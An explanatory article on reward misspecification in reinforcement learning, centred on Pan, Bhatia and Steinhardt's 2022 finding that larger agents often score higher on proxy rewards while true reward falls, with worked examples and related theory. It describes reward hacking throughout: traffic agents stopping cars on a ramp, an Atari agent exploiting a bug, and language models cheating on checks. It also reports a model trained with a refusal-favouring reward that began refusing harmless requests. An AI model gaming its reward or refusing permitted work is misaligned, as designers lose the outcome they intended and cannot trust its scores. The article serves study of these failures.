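# Why larger reinforcement-learning agents can score better on proxy rewards while their true reward falls

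## Proxy rewards, true rewards and more capable agents

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that raise a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used this method to control robots, play Go and Atari games, and make language models follow instructions. The designer chooses the reward, but in most practical problems cannot specify exactly what the agent should achieve, and so trains it on an approximation called the proxy reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported that larger neural networks often scored higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true reward, which measures what the designer intended. The true reward fell in five of their nine test cases. Researchers have since disagreed about whether network size is the cause.

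### How an agent learns from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, a primer on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, describes the process as a loop. At each step, the environment has a state, which is a complete description of the situation. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward. For a household cleaning robot, the state includes where the robot is and which rooms are dirty, the observation is a camera image, the actions are motor commands, and the reward might be one point for each clean room.

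The rule that picks the action is the policy. In the work discussed below the policy is a neural network: the observation goes in as a list of numbers, and out comes, typically, a probability for each possible action. What those probabilities are depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training changes the parameters so as to raise the return, which is the total reward over a run. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that

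return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of one point at each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The environment and the policy are usually both partly random, so the objective is to maximize the expected return, which is the average over all possible runs, weighted by probability.

In one common family of methods, the agent attempts the task many times with its current policy. The training algorithm compares the return that followed each action with the return expected from that state, then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make better-than-expected actions more likely. This repeats, often for millions of steps. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer wants. If a cleaning robot gets a point whenever its dirt sensor reads zero, covering the sensor earns the same reward as cleaning the floor.

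### Why designers settle for a proxy

Suppose the owners of a video site want a recommender system that leaves viewers satisfied. Satisfaction is hard to measure, and the company may learn that viewers regret the time they spent only weeks later, or never. The servers log minutes watched immediately, so the engineers train the system on that instead. Pan and colleagues cite the example of YouTube, where reliance on such metrics led the company to overemphasise watch-time and harm user satisfaction.

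In this story, the agent trains on a proxy reward, minutes watched. The true reward, satisfaction, measures what the designer wants. Any difference between the two is a misspecification.

Engineers use proxies when measurements are slow or missing, but also when the true reward is hard to specify or expensive to measure. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else sensibly against each other. For language models the obstacle is usually cost, since training needs a very large number of human judgements of quality, which are expensive and noisy, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Engineers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons between pairs of answers and train a second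 network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores everything the language model writes. Alternatively, engineers use automatic checks, which tend to score what is easy to verify, such as a keyword, a format or a matching final answer.

Outside the laboratory, people use proxy rewards because nobody has a formula for the true reward. In experiments, researchers choose a second measure to serve as the true reward, keep it out of training, and use it to judge the agent afterwards. Any finding that the true reward fell therefore depends on which measure they chose.

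### Falling short and doing harm

The general problem goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is vaguer than it sounds. A proxy might deliver less than it promised while still pulling the true reward up, or its pursuit might drag the true reward down, and the adage fits either outcome. Reward hacking, in the strict sense, means gaining proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. (Plenty of researchers use the term more loosely, for any score the agent did not honestly earn.)

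Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a simple model in which selecting for a higher proxy score raises the true score, but by a smaller amount. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent random noise. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to how much each varies. If both follow a bell curve with mean zero and the same variance, an answer with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected true score of 3. On average, the true score rises by half as much as the proxy score, and the rest of the gain is noise. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier taxonomy.

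Gao and colleagues use the term "extremal Goodhart" for cases where the link between proxy and true reward holds in familiar situations but not outside them. Suppose that, among the answers used to train a reward model, the longer one was always better. The reward model will then give longer answers higher scores, and a language model trained against it will write longer and longer answers, even after the extra words stop helping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose and then declined as optimisation went on. The noise model cannot produce a decline, so they attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

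Both outcomes appear in recent work on language models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying reward hacking, the true reward levelled off in two models when cheating began and fell in two others. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images. When they rewarded only the format of answers about charts, the reward grew 4.7-fold and accuracy grew 1.1-fold. On another task, deciding whether a request was safe to answer, they used a reward that strongly favoured refusing. Their smallest model began refusing harmless requests, and a much larger judge model rated its answers almost one point lower on a ten-point scale than its answers before reinforcement learning.

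The contrast is less clear than it appears from those numbers, because Yao and colleagues also report some decline in judged quality on the chart task, where accuracy had risen slightly. On that task, the proxy merely fell short if accuracy is the true reward, but it did harm if the judge's rating is.

### A formal definition, and its limits

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal definition. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the expected return J on the proxy and lowers it on the true reward:

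J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

One illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. A robot that switches from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic therefore raises its proxy reward by 1 and lowers its true reward by 1. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no change of plan that raises the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

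Such safe proxies are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable, but knowing this does little to predict the outcome of a given training run. For example, if the attic-only robot starts out idle and learns to clean the attic, its true reward rises from 0 to 1.

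Whether the true reward has fallen depends on what it is compared with. Laidlaw and colleagues compare it with the true reward earned by a base policy, the ordinary or starting behaviour. On their definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. A mediocre result that still beats the base policy therefore does not count as hacking.

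### Measuring how far a policy has moved

When comparing an agent with the base policy, it helps to know how far training has moved the agent from that policy. One way to describe this is with the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. Suppose a robot alternates forever between mopping and charging, starting with mopping, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. The mopping steps have weights 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and the charging steps have weights 1/2, 1/8, 1/32 and so on. When all the weights are scaled to sum to 1, mopping has an occupancy of 2/3 and charging 1/3. If mopping earns 3 points and charging earns none, the return on the same scale is 2/3 × 3 = 2.

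Return is the sum of occupancy times reward over every state and action. Training changes the occupancy but not the reward for each action. A proxy can closely match the true reward on what the base policy usually does but differ greatly on what it almost never does. That difference has little effect on return until training makes those rare actions more common.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy p and a base policy q, it is the sum over all outputs x of

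p(x) × ln( p(x) / q(x) )

If the base policy gives answer A or answer B with equal probability, and training changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be 0 if training changed nothing, and about 0.69 if the trained policy always answered A. Engineers who train language models commonly subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to keep the trained model near its starting point.

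The size of the KL divergence doesn't show whether a policy has got worse. Gao and colleagues point out that changes that don't affect the reward still increase it, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Agents that move through a world face a further problem, because in practice the penalty compares the probabilities of actions. A driver who takes one wrong exit has changed a single action but spends the rest of the trip on another road. The occupancy measure reflects the change of road, which is part of Laidlaw and colleagues' case for using it instead.

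### What makes an agent more capable

How far an agent can move also depends on its capabilities. Pan and colleagues use the term optimisation power for the range of policies an agent can effectively search, and they raise it in four ways. They add or widen network layers so that the network can represent more complicated rules. They train for more steps, which gives the algorithm longer to find those rules. They allow finer actions, since a simulated car that can set its acceleration precisely has more options than one limited to a few coarse settings. They also improve the observations, as a better camera would, so that the policy can respond to differences it previously could not detect.

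Giving an agent a wider range of policies can never lower the highest proxy reward it can get, but the true reward may rise or fall. A slightly extended version of another of Skalse and colleagues' cleaning examples shows why. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, while the proxy reward is 1 for any room. A robot with enough battery for one room gets a proxy reward of 1, and if it cleans the kitchen, the true reward is 3. If it has enough battery for two rooms, the proxy reward rises to 2, but the true reward falls to 2.5 if it picks the attic and bedroom. If it can clean all three, the proxy reward rises to 3 and the true reward to 5.5. Whether more capable agents do more harm therefore can't be deduced from the definitions alone and has to be tested by experiment.

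Most of the experiments vary the number of parameters, which is easy to count but only a rough measure of capability. Pan and colleagues caution that larger models do not always make more capable agents, and they varied training time, actions and observations partly to check this. A large network that trains badly may learn a cruder policy than a small one that trains well. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with language models, the larger of the two policies already had the higher true score before reinforcement learning began, so comparing sizes also meant comparing starting points.

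The results so far support three different answers. Pan and colleagues argue that capability worsens the harm, because a more capable agent is better at finding policies that score well on a flawed reward but poorly on the true one. Gao and colleagues, who tested only two policy sizes, found that the quality of the reward signal mattered a great deal and the size of the agent hardly at all. Yao and colleagues found that larger models exploited the same flawed reward less, with the share of hacked answers falling from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion.

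## The 2022 experiments: nine flawed rewards in four simulations

To test whether more capable agents do more harm, Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and measured how the proxy and true rewards changed with network size. Much of the earlier work either studied reward hacking in small grid worlds, such as a 5-by-7 plot of tomatoes, or mentioned it in passing while studying games. Pan and colleagues wanted richer settings in which a designer has to balance several aims, so they chose four simulators.

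### The four simulators

The traffic simulator has two road layouts. In one, cars from an on-ramp join a straight stretch of highway. In the other, the bottleneck, a highway narrows from four lanes to two and then to one. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. The agent drives the rest. In the bottleneck, it drives one to four cars among ten to twenty simulated human drivers. It observes the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars immediately ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration of each car it drives.

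In the COVID simulator, the agent acts as a public-health authority for a population with the demographics and hospitals of Austin, Texas. An epidemic model moves people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Social-distancing rules have five stages. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and raises, lowers or keeps the current stage.

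The glucose simulator models a patient with Type 1 diabetes who eats meals and wears a sensor that gives noisy readings of blood sugar. Every five minutes the agent sees the last four hours of readings and insulin doses, 96 numbers in all, and decides how much insulin to give. The software extends a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

Riverraid is an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and scores points by destroying enemies. The agent receives the raw screen pixels and picks one of 18 actions for moving or shooting.

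### Training and network size

For traffic and COVID, Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the policy. For glucose they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience and gives the policy a bonus for keeping some randomness. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of the game at once. All three algorithms train an actor network, which is the policy, and a critic network, which estimates the expected return from a given state.

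Pan and colleagues made the actor and critic wider and deeper together, keeping the two networks the same size. This increased the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. Widening alone adds parameters quickly. For example, widening two neighbouring layers from 16 to 1,600 units each increases the number of connections between them from 256 (16 × 16) to 2.56 million.

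The critic grew along with the actor, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a policy that can express more complicated rules from the effect of a better estimate of the return. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may be a second confound. The researchers took their other training settings from the simulators' original code but chose the learning rate themselves, and they do not say in their description of the protocol whether it changed with network size.

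"Larger" is also relative here. In the on-ramp task, one of the smaller policies that behaved acceptably had a single hidden layer of four units.

### Three kinds of flawed reward

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by the kind of mistake the designer makes. In a misweighting, the designer includes the right things but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city's true reward subtracts one point for each minute of commuting and one for each unit of acceleration. A proxy that subtracts only a tenth of a point per unit of acceleration is misweighted. A driving plan with 10 minutes of commuting and 2 units of acceleration earns −12 on the true reward and −10.2 on the proxy. A jerkier plan, with 8 minutes and 5 units, earns −13 on the true reward and −8.5 on the proxy. Training on the proxy therefore favours the jerkier plan, even though its true reward is lower.

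In an ontological error, the designer uses the wrong quantity to capture the right concept. Congestion can mean long commutes or low speeds, and a designer who cares about commutes might track speed instead. In a scope error, the designer measures over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The nine cases were as follows. "Harm" means that the true reward fell as the networks grew.

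| Simulator | Type of error | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Harm? | Phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontological | Short commutes, gentle driving | Uses average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
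| Traffic | Scope | Short commutes, gentle driving | Monitors speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Misweighting | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Penalises health costs too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ontological | Balance of health, economic and political costs | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Points scored while moving smoothly | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
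| Riverraid | Ontological | Game score | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Ontological | Low expected cost of treatment | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of them, Pan and colleagues report a phase transition, a network size at which the agent's behaviour changed in kind and the true reward dropped sharply. In the fifth, the glucose case, the true reward fell without such a threshold. Whether the sharp drops are as sudden as they look is disputed.

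The true reward fell in one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. There are far too few cases to conclude that measuring the wrong thing (an ontological error) is worse than giving the right thing the wrong weight (a misweighting). If chance alone had decided which four of those eight cases did harm, a split of at least three to one in either direction would occur about half the time (in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements).

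The categories also overlap. The COVID proxy that ignores political cost counts as an ontological error, but leaving a term out of a sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Reclassifying it as a misweighting would change the tally to two of five misweightings and two of three ontological errors.

Five in nine is also not an estimate of how often flawed rewards do harm in practice. The researchers invented the proxies themselves, and four of the nine come from the traffic simulator, where three did harm. In the abstract of the conference version, Pan and colleagues wrote that more capable agents "typically" exploit a flawed reward in this way. In their February 2022 revision they used "often", and that word fits the count better.

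### What the larger agents did

The clearest failure occurred in the on-ramp simulation, where the proxy was average speed and the true reward depended on commute time. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp instead of merging.

Keeping cars on the ramp can raise the average speed, which is the proxy reward. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge and everyone drives at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp cars stand still and the other 18 speed up to 25, the average rises to 22.5, but the two ramp cars never arrive.

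Even a tiny network can represent "brake, whatever the observation", so the smaller networks probably failed to learn this policy because training did not lead them to it, not because they had too few parameters. The best-scoring version may need finer timing, though. Pan and colleagues did not test whether training or network size was the reason, and they give no comparable description of behaviour for the lane-change and near-merge cases.

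The COVID agents are harder to judge. Their proxy combined public health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before intensive-care wards began to fill, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This is better policy by both measures in the proxy. The true reward fell because it also includes political cost, on the grounds that strict rules without visible infection may cause unrest. Someone who put little weight on political cost would prefer the larger agents.

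*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reuses the simulator but gives a less favorable account of this proxy, in which the agent keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low. That is hard to reconcile with a low average level of restrictions. Differences in training may explain the discrepancy, but the two accounts at least show that a proxy's name isn't enough to predict how an agent trained on it will behave.

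In the glucose case, Pan and colleagues trained the agent to reduce a medical index of the risk from abnormal blood sugar, and used the expected cost of treatment as the true reward. They reason that a poorer patient may choose the cheapest treatment plan even if it isn't the safest. The cost includes insulin at $0.32 a unit and expected hospital visits at $1,350 each. Larger networks reduced the risk more than smaller ones, but they used more insulin, and the total cost rose.

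At those prices, one hospital visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Giving an extra 10 units a day for 20 days costs $64, so an agent that does this has to lower the chance of a visit by nearly 5 percentage points to break even. If insulin cost half as much, half that reduction would be enough. The finding that the larger networks did worse therefore depends on American drug prices as well as on the agents.

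One Riverraid proxy stayed aligned with the true reward as the networks grew, even though it discouraged shooting. It rewarded the plane for surviving and penalised it for firing, so the ideal flight was what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run". The true reward was the ordinary game score, which includes points for destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. Larger networks mostly shot less, but they also steered better and survived much longer, so they passed more checkpoints.

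Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation keeps running, which earns a high pacifist reward. This is one of the study's clearest examples of exploiting a reward, but it is counted as harmless because the tally covers only whether the true reward fell as network size increased.

### More training, finer actions and better observations

Pan and colleagues also raised optimisation power in three other ways, trying each in a single simulator.

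The Riverraid experiment varied the number of training steps. The true reward was for surviving as long as possible while moving smoothly, but the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose early in training, and then further training raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward.

This supports the general claim but seems inconsistent with the main results, in which the Riverraid misweighting is one of the four cases where larger networks did no harm. The two results may not concern exactly the same flaw, since one describes the true reward in terms of survival and the other in terms of points. If they do, the flaw was exposed by more training but not by more parameters. "Optimisation power" would then refer loosely to several things that can have different effects, and a finding about one wouldn't necessarily apply to the others.

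An experiment in the traffic simulator varied the precision of the agent's actions by rounding the acceleration that the network output, while keeping the network the same size. At a resolution of 0.5, for instance, an output of 0.37 becomes 0.5, and at 0.1 it becomes 0.4. Finer resolution left the proxy reward roughly constant but lowered the true reward.

In the COVID simulator, testing more of the population at random gave the agent a better daily picture of the epidemic. Again the proxy reward showed no clear change, while the true reward tended to fall slightly.

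Proxy scores stayed flat in the traffic and COVID checks, which complicates Pan and colleagues' explanation that more capable agents are better at exploiting the proxy. Under the strict definition of reward hacking, which requires a gain in proxy reward, these cases do not qualify.

One possible explanation is that many policies earn about the same proxy reward but very different true rewards, and that finer actions or better observations change which of them training settles on. The proxy would then not steer training away from the worse ones. A designer who can see only the proxy would find this harder to detect than ordinary reward hacking, because there would be no suspicious improvement to investigate.

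### Correlation between proxy and true reward

To check whether the larger agents did harm only because these proxies were terrible to begin with, Pan and colleagues measured how closely the proxy and true rewards moved together. For a given network size, they took two saved copies of the policy, one from the first 1% of training and one from the point where it earned its highest proxy reward. They ran each copy 30 times and computed the Pearson correlation between the two rewards over those runs. A value of 1 means the rewards rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in proportion as the other rises.

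In most cases, the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, and hacking happened anyway. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones, but still high. It was negative only in the on-ramp case where the proxy used speed in place of commute time. Hacking was absent when the correlation was very high and greatest when it was negative.

Proxy and true rewards can be positively correlated even when the true reward falls, because the correlation compares runs of one policy, whereas the fall is a difference between policies. Suppose that three runs of a small agent earn proxy rewards of 10, 12 and 14 and true rewards of 10, 12 and 14. Three runs of a large agent earn proxy rewards of 20, 22 and 24 and true rewards of 4, 6 and 8. For each agent the correlation is 1, because chance differences between runs change both rewards by the same amount. Yet going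 from the small agent to the large one raises the average proxy reward by 10 and lowers the average true reward by 6. The fact that a proxy tracks the true reward on an existing policy is therefore weak evidence that it will still do so when training produces a different one.

The correlation between the proxy and true rewards can even change sign depending on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues measured it under a policy that imitates ordinary human driving, and found a clear positive correlation between the reward for speed and the reward for short commutes. They compared individual moments of driving rather than whole runs, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the negative one from 2022, but the contrast makes sense. Faster traffic means shorter commutes when all the cars keep moving, but not once some are parked on the ramp.

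Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate of the correlation. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.5 over 30 runs is compatible with a real value from about 0.17 to 0.73. The estimates are good enough to show that most of these proxies were not hopeless, but too rough to rank them by small differences.

### How much training luck could matter

Training the same network twice on the same reward can produce quite different policies, because the starting parameters and much of the agent's exploration are random. Researchers usually account for this by repeating the training with several random seeds (the numbers that fix those random choices) and reporting how much the results vary. Neither the description of the 2022 experiments nor the appendix on network size gives the number of seeds or the variation between them.

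When Pan and colleagues assembled a benchmark for detecting misbehaving agents, they averaged each finished policy's scores over repeated runs, 5 in the traffic simulation and 32 in the COVID simulation. This reduces the effect of luck in the simulator but not in training, since every run uses the same trained policy.

The benchmark includes 23 policies for the on-ramp case with speed as the proxy, and between 10 and 16 for each of the other four traffic and COVID cases it covers. One unlucky training run could hardly create a trend across that many networks. It could more easily shift the network size at which true reward seems to drop, or make a gradual decline look abrupt, so the evidence that true reward falls is stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold.

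The benchmark includes two traffic misweightings, apparently the same two as in the main experiment. Only one of them counts as harmful in the main results, but one of the researchers labelled most of the policies in both as problematic (seven of ten in one, nine of twelve in the other). This raises a question about the case marked harmless, although the labels compare policies with one another, so they may mean only that some were clearly worse than the rest. Still, classifying each case as harmful or harmless takes a good deal of judgement.

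Later work makes it unlikely that the harm itself was a fluke. Laidlaw and colleagues retrained agents in the traffic, COVID and glucose simulators with five seeds each, mainly to test safeguards. Without the safeguards, training on the proxy gave a median true reward far below that of an ordinary base policy in all three. Relative to the size of the drop, results varied most between seeds in the COVID simulator. The median there was −29.6, with a standard deviation of 6.9, compared with −12.3 for the base policy. However, the study compared kinds of safeguard rather than network sizes, so it doesn't give the same support to the trend with size.

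### The choice of true reward

All these counts use the 2022 study's true rewards, but other researchers who used the glucose simulator swapped the true and proxy rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* and Laidlaw and colleagues both treat health risk as the true reward and financial cost as the proxy. In their version, the agent saves money on insulin while the patient's blood sugar goes far outside the healthy range.

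Using health risk as the true reward is closer to the simulator's original purpose. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained their agent on a measure of health risk that assigns equal risk to blood sugar levels of 70 and 280 milligrams per decilitre. Pan and colleagues are themselves not quite consistent about which reward is the true one. In their summary of the nine cases, they describe the glucose objective as minimising health risk, but in their text they make cost the true reward and health the proxy.

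If the designer wants health, then the agents in the 2022 glucose experiment trained on the right reward, and the larger networks did better on it. The case would no longer count as a flawed reward, leaving harm in four of the remaining eight cases.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses the rewards from the 2022 study without ranking one above the other. It tests whether a method that builds a reward from a person's preferences, without running the simulator, can recover whatever goal that person has. For each simulator, it therefore treats each of two rewards in turn as the true one. In the glucose simulator, one puts health risk first, and the other puts the cost of treatment and the risk of death first. In the traffic simulator, one of the two is average speed, which led the larger agents in the 2022 study to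 block the on-ramp.

This doesn't undo the 2022 findings. With those agents, average speed rose while commutes got longer, whichever of the two a city cares about. But calling this "harm" adds a judgement. Hardly anyone would dispute that judgement in the on-ramp case, since a car that never leaves the ramp is no use to its passengers. It is more open to dispute in the COVID case, where it depends on how politically damaging early restrictions are, and in the glucose case it depends on whether the patient is short of money.

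The health-based true reward in the glucose simulator is also unsafe to maximise. Fox and colleagues point out that their risk measure can only subtract points, so an agent loses the fewest by ending the simulation as early as possible, which it does by letting the patient's blood sugar reach an unsafe level.

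## The case that more capable agents do more harm with a flawed reward

Nine cases alone cannot show that greater capability causes the harm, but there is also a general argument that it does. A more capable agent has more policies to choose from, and it chooses by proxy reward. Several mathematical results develop this argument, some under much stronger assumptions than others.

### More policies to choose from

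Suppose a large agent can carry out every policy that a small agent can, and some others too. Its best proxy return must then be at least as high as the small agent's:

best J_proxy (large agent) ≥ best J_proxy (small agent)

A larger agent can earn at least as high a proxy return as a smaller one because it can follow any policy the smaller one can. Its true return may still be lower. If one of its additional policies earns the highest proxy return, an agent that maximises the proxy will switch to that policy, regardless of the policy's true return.

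This mostly holds for neural networks. A wide network can copy a narrow one by setting the weights of its extra units to zero, and a deep network can usually copy a shallow one if its extra layers pass their inputs along unchanged. An agent with finer actions or better observations can likewise copy a less precise one by ignoring the extra precision.

The weaker assumption is that training finds the best policy available to each agent. Skalse and colleagues avoid it because deep reinforcement learning results are often highly random and suboptimal. If a large network trains badly and gets a lower proxy score than a small one, the argument gives no reason to expect its true reward to be lower.

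Even when training works perfectly, the argument doesn't prove that the extra policies are harmful. Gaining policies can't lower the best available true return either, and the policy with the highest proxy return may also be better for the designer. In the Riverraid simulation, the larger networks mostly gained better steering, which raised both rewards. To conclude that the true reward will probably fall, and not just that it may, we need some reason to think that policies with very high proxy returns tend to be bad.

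### A worked example: one car on the ramp

The merging task that Pan and colleagues simulated provides one such reason. In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten cars are on a 1,000-metre stretch of highway, and an agent drives an eleventh car waiting on the ramp. The proxy reward is the mean speed of all the cars, and the true reward is higher when the mean commute is shorter. If the agent merges, the highway cars have to make room and everyone drives at 20 metres per second. If it stays on the ramp until the simulation ends at 600 seconds, the others can drive at 25 metres per second.

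| | Agent merges | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ten highway cars | 20 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| **Mean speed (proxy)** | **20 m/s** | **22.7 m/s** |
| Commute of each highway car | 50 s | 40 s |
| Commute of the ramp car | 50 s | 600 s |
| **Mean commute** | **50 s** | **90.9 s** |

An agent that has only learned to merge can reach a mean speed of at most 20. An agent that can also find the stopping policy will choose it, because stopping raises the proxy reward by nearly 14%, but the mean commute gets 82% longer. Mean speed can rise even as commutes get longer because a stopped car adds only one zero to the average speed, while its commute grows with every second it waits.

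Whether stopping does harm depends on how long the ramp car waits and how many cars are on the highway. Stopping would shorten the mean commute if the ramp car had to wait less than 150 seconds. It would also do so if there were more than 55 cars on the highway, since each of them saves 10 seconds and the ramp car loses 550. In either case the larger agent's policy would be better by the designer's own measure, though one passenger would still be stuck on the ramp.

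### When the proxy leaves something out

A more general reason to expect harm is that the things people care about often compete for the same resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, but they can't all keep growing because they share limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy.

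The paper's example is a recommender system. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

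Suppose the system starts with values of 1 for revenue and engagement quality and 7 for diversity and well-being. This uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100) and gives a utility of 16. As the robot raises revenue and engagement quality at the expense of the other two, it may pass through a point where all four attributes equal 5 and utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy can still increase, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

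Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the optimisation wouldn't have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. Utility falls without limit if two more conditions hold. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. That is, for any given level of utility, some minimum for that attribute is low enough that optimisation ends at or below that level. The first condition is also necessary. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct an incomplete proxy, and a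 way of optimising it, for which utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

They also give a simpler set of sufficient conditions. The utility and the resource cost must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and the cost of an extra unit of an attribute must never shrink towards zero. As an attribute grows, the extra utility per extra unit of resources must never increase and must approach zero.

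As an illustration, take a repair shop that cares about speed, x, and care, y, both measured relative to a normal level of 0. Each extra unit of speed costs one unit of care, so x + y can't exceed 0. The utility has diminishing returns in both:

U = (1 − e⁻ˣ) + (1 − e⁻ʸ)

If the shop starts out slow and careful, with speed x = −1 and care y = 1, the utility is about −1.1. A robot rewarded only for speed first raises the utility to 0, at x = 0. As x increases further, the utility falls at an increasing rate, to −1.1 at x = 1, −18.1 at x = 3 and −146 at x = 5. If care can't drop below −3, the utility can't fall below −18.1.

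This argument depends on diminishing returns. If the utility were 2x + y instead, each unit of speed would be worth more than the care given up for it, so the robot could keep increasing utility forever.

The model doesn't include a network or its size, so the closest thing to capability is how far the robot can raise speed. A robot that can raise it only to the normal level leaves the shop as well off as it can be, but one that can raise it further does harm. Unlike the nesting argument, the capability argument therefore gives a reason why very high proxy scores should come with low true ones.

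This argument applies only once the agent has to trade one thing for another. An unskilled agent usually wastes resources, so it can improve on everything at once by becoming more skilled, as the Riverraid agents did.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the result. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, the designer can choose a proxy for which every gain is also a gain in utility. The designer can also keep updating the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the robot makes small enough changes between updates and never destroys an omitted attribute for no benefit. Without that last assumption, the robot might ruin something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only sure way to prevent a loss is to turn the robot off immediately.

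### Why a proxy can be safe for a small agent and not for a large one

Skalse and colleagues proved that only constant or equivalent rewards are unhackable for agents that can use every possible policy. They found that more proxies can be safe when agents have fewer policies available, which makes their work relevant to agent size.

Under their definition, a proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of the agent's policies in opposite orders. If a small agent has such a pair, so does every larger agent that can do all that the small one can. A proxy that is hackable for the small agent is therefore hackable for the larger one too, and the larger agent's extra policies can make a previously safe proxy hackable.

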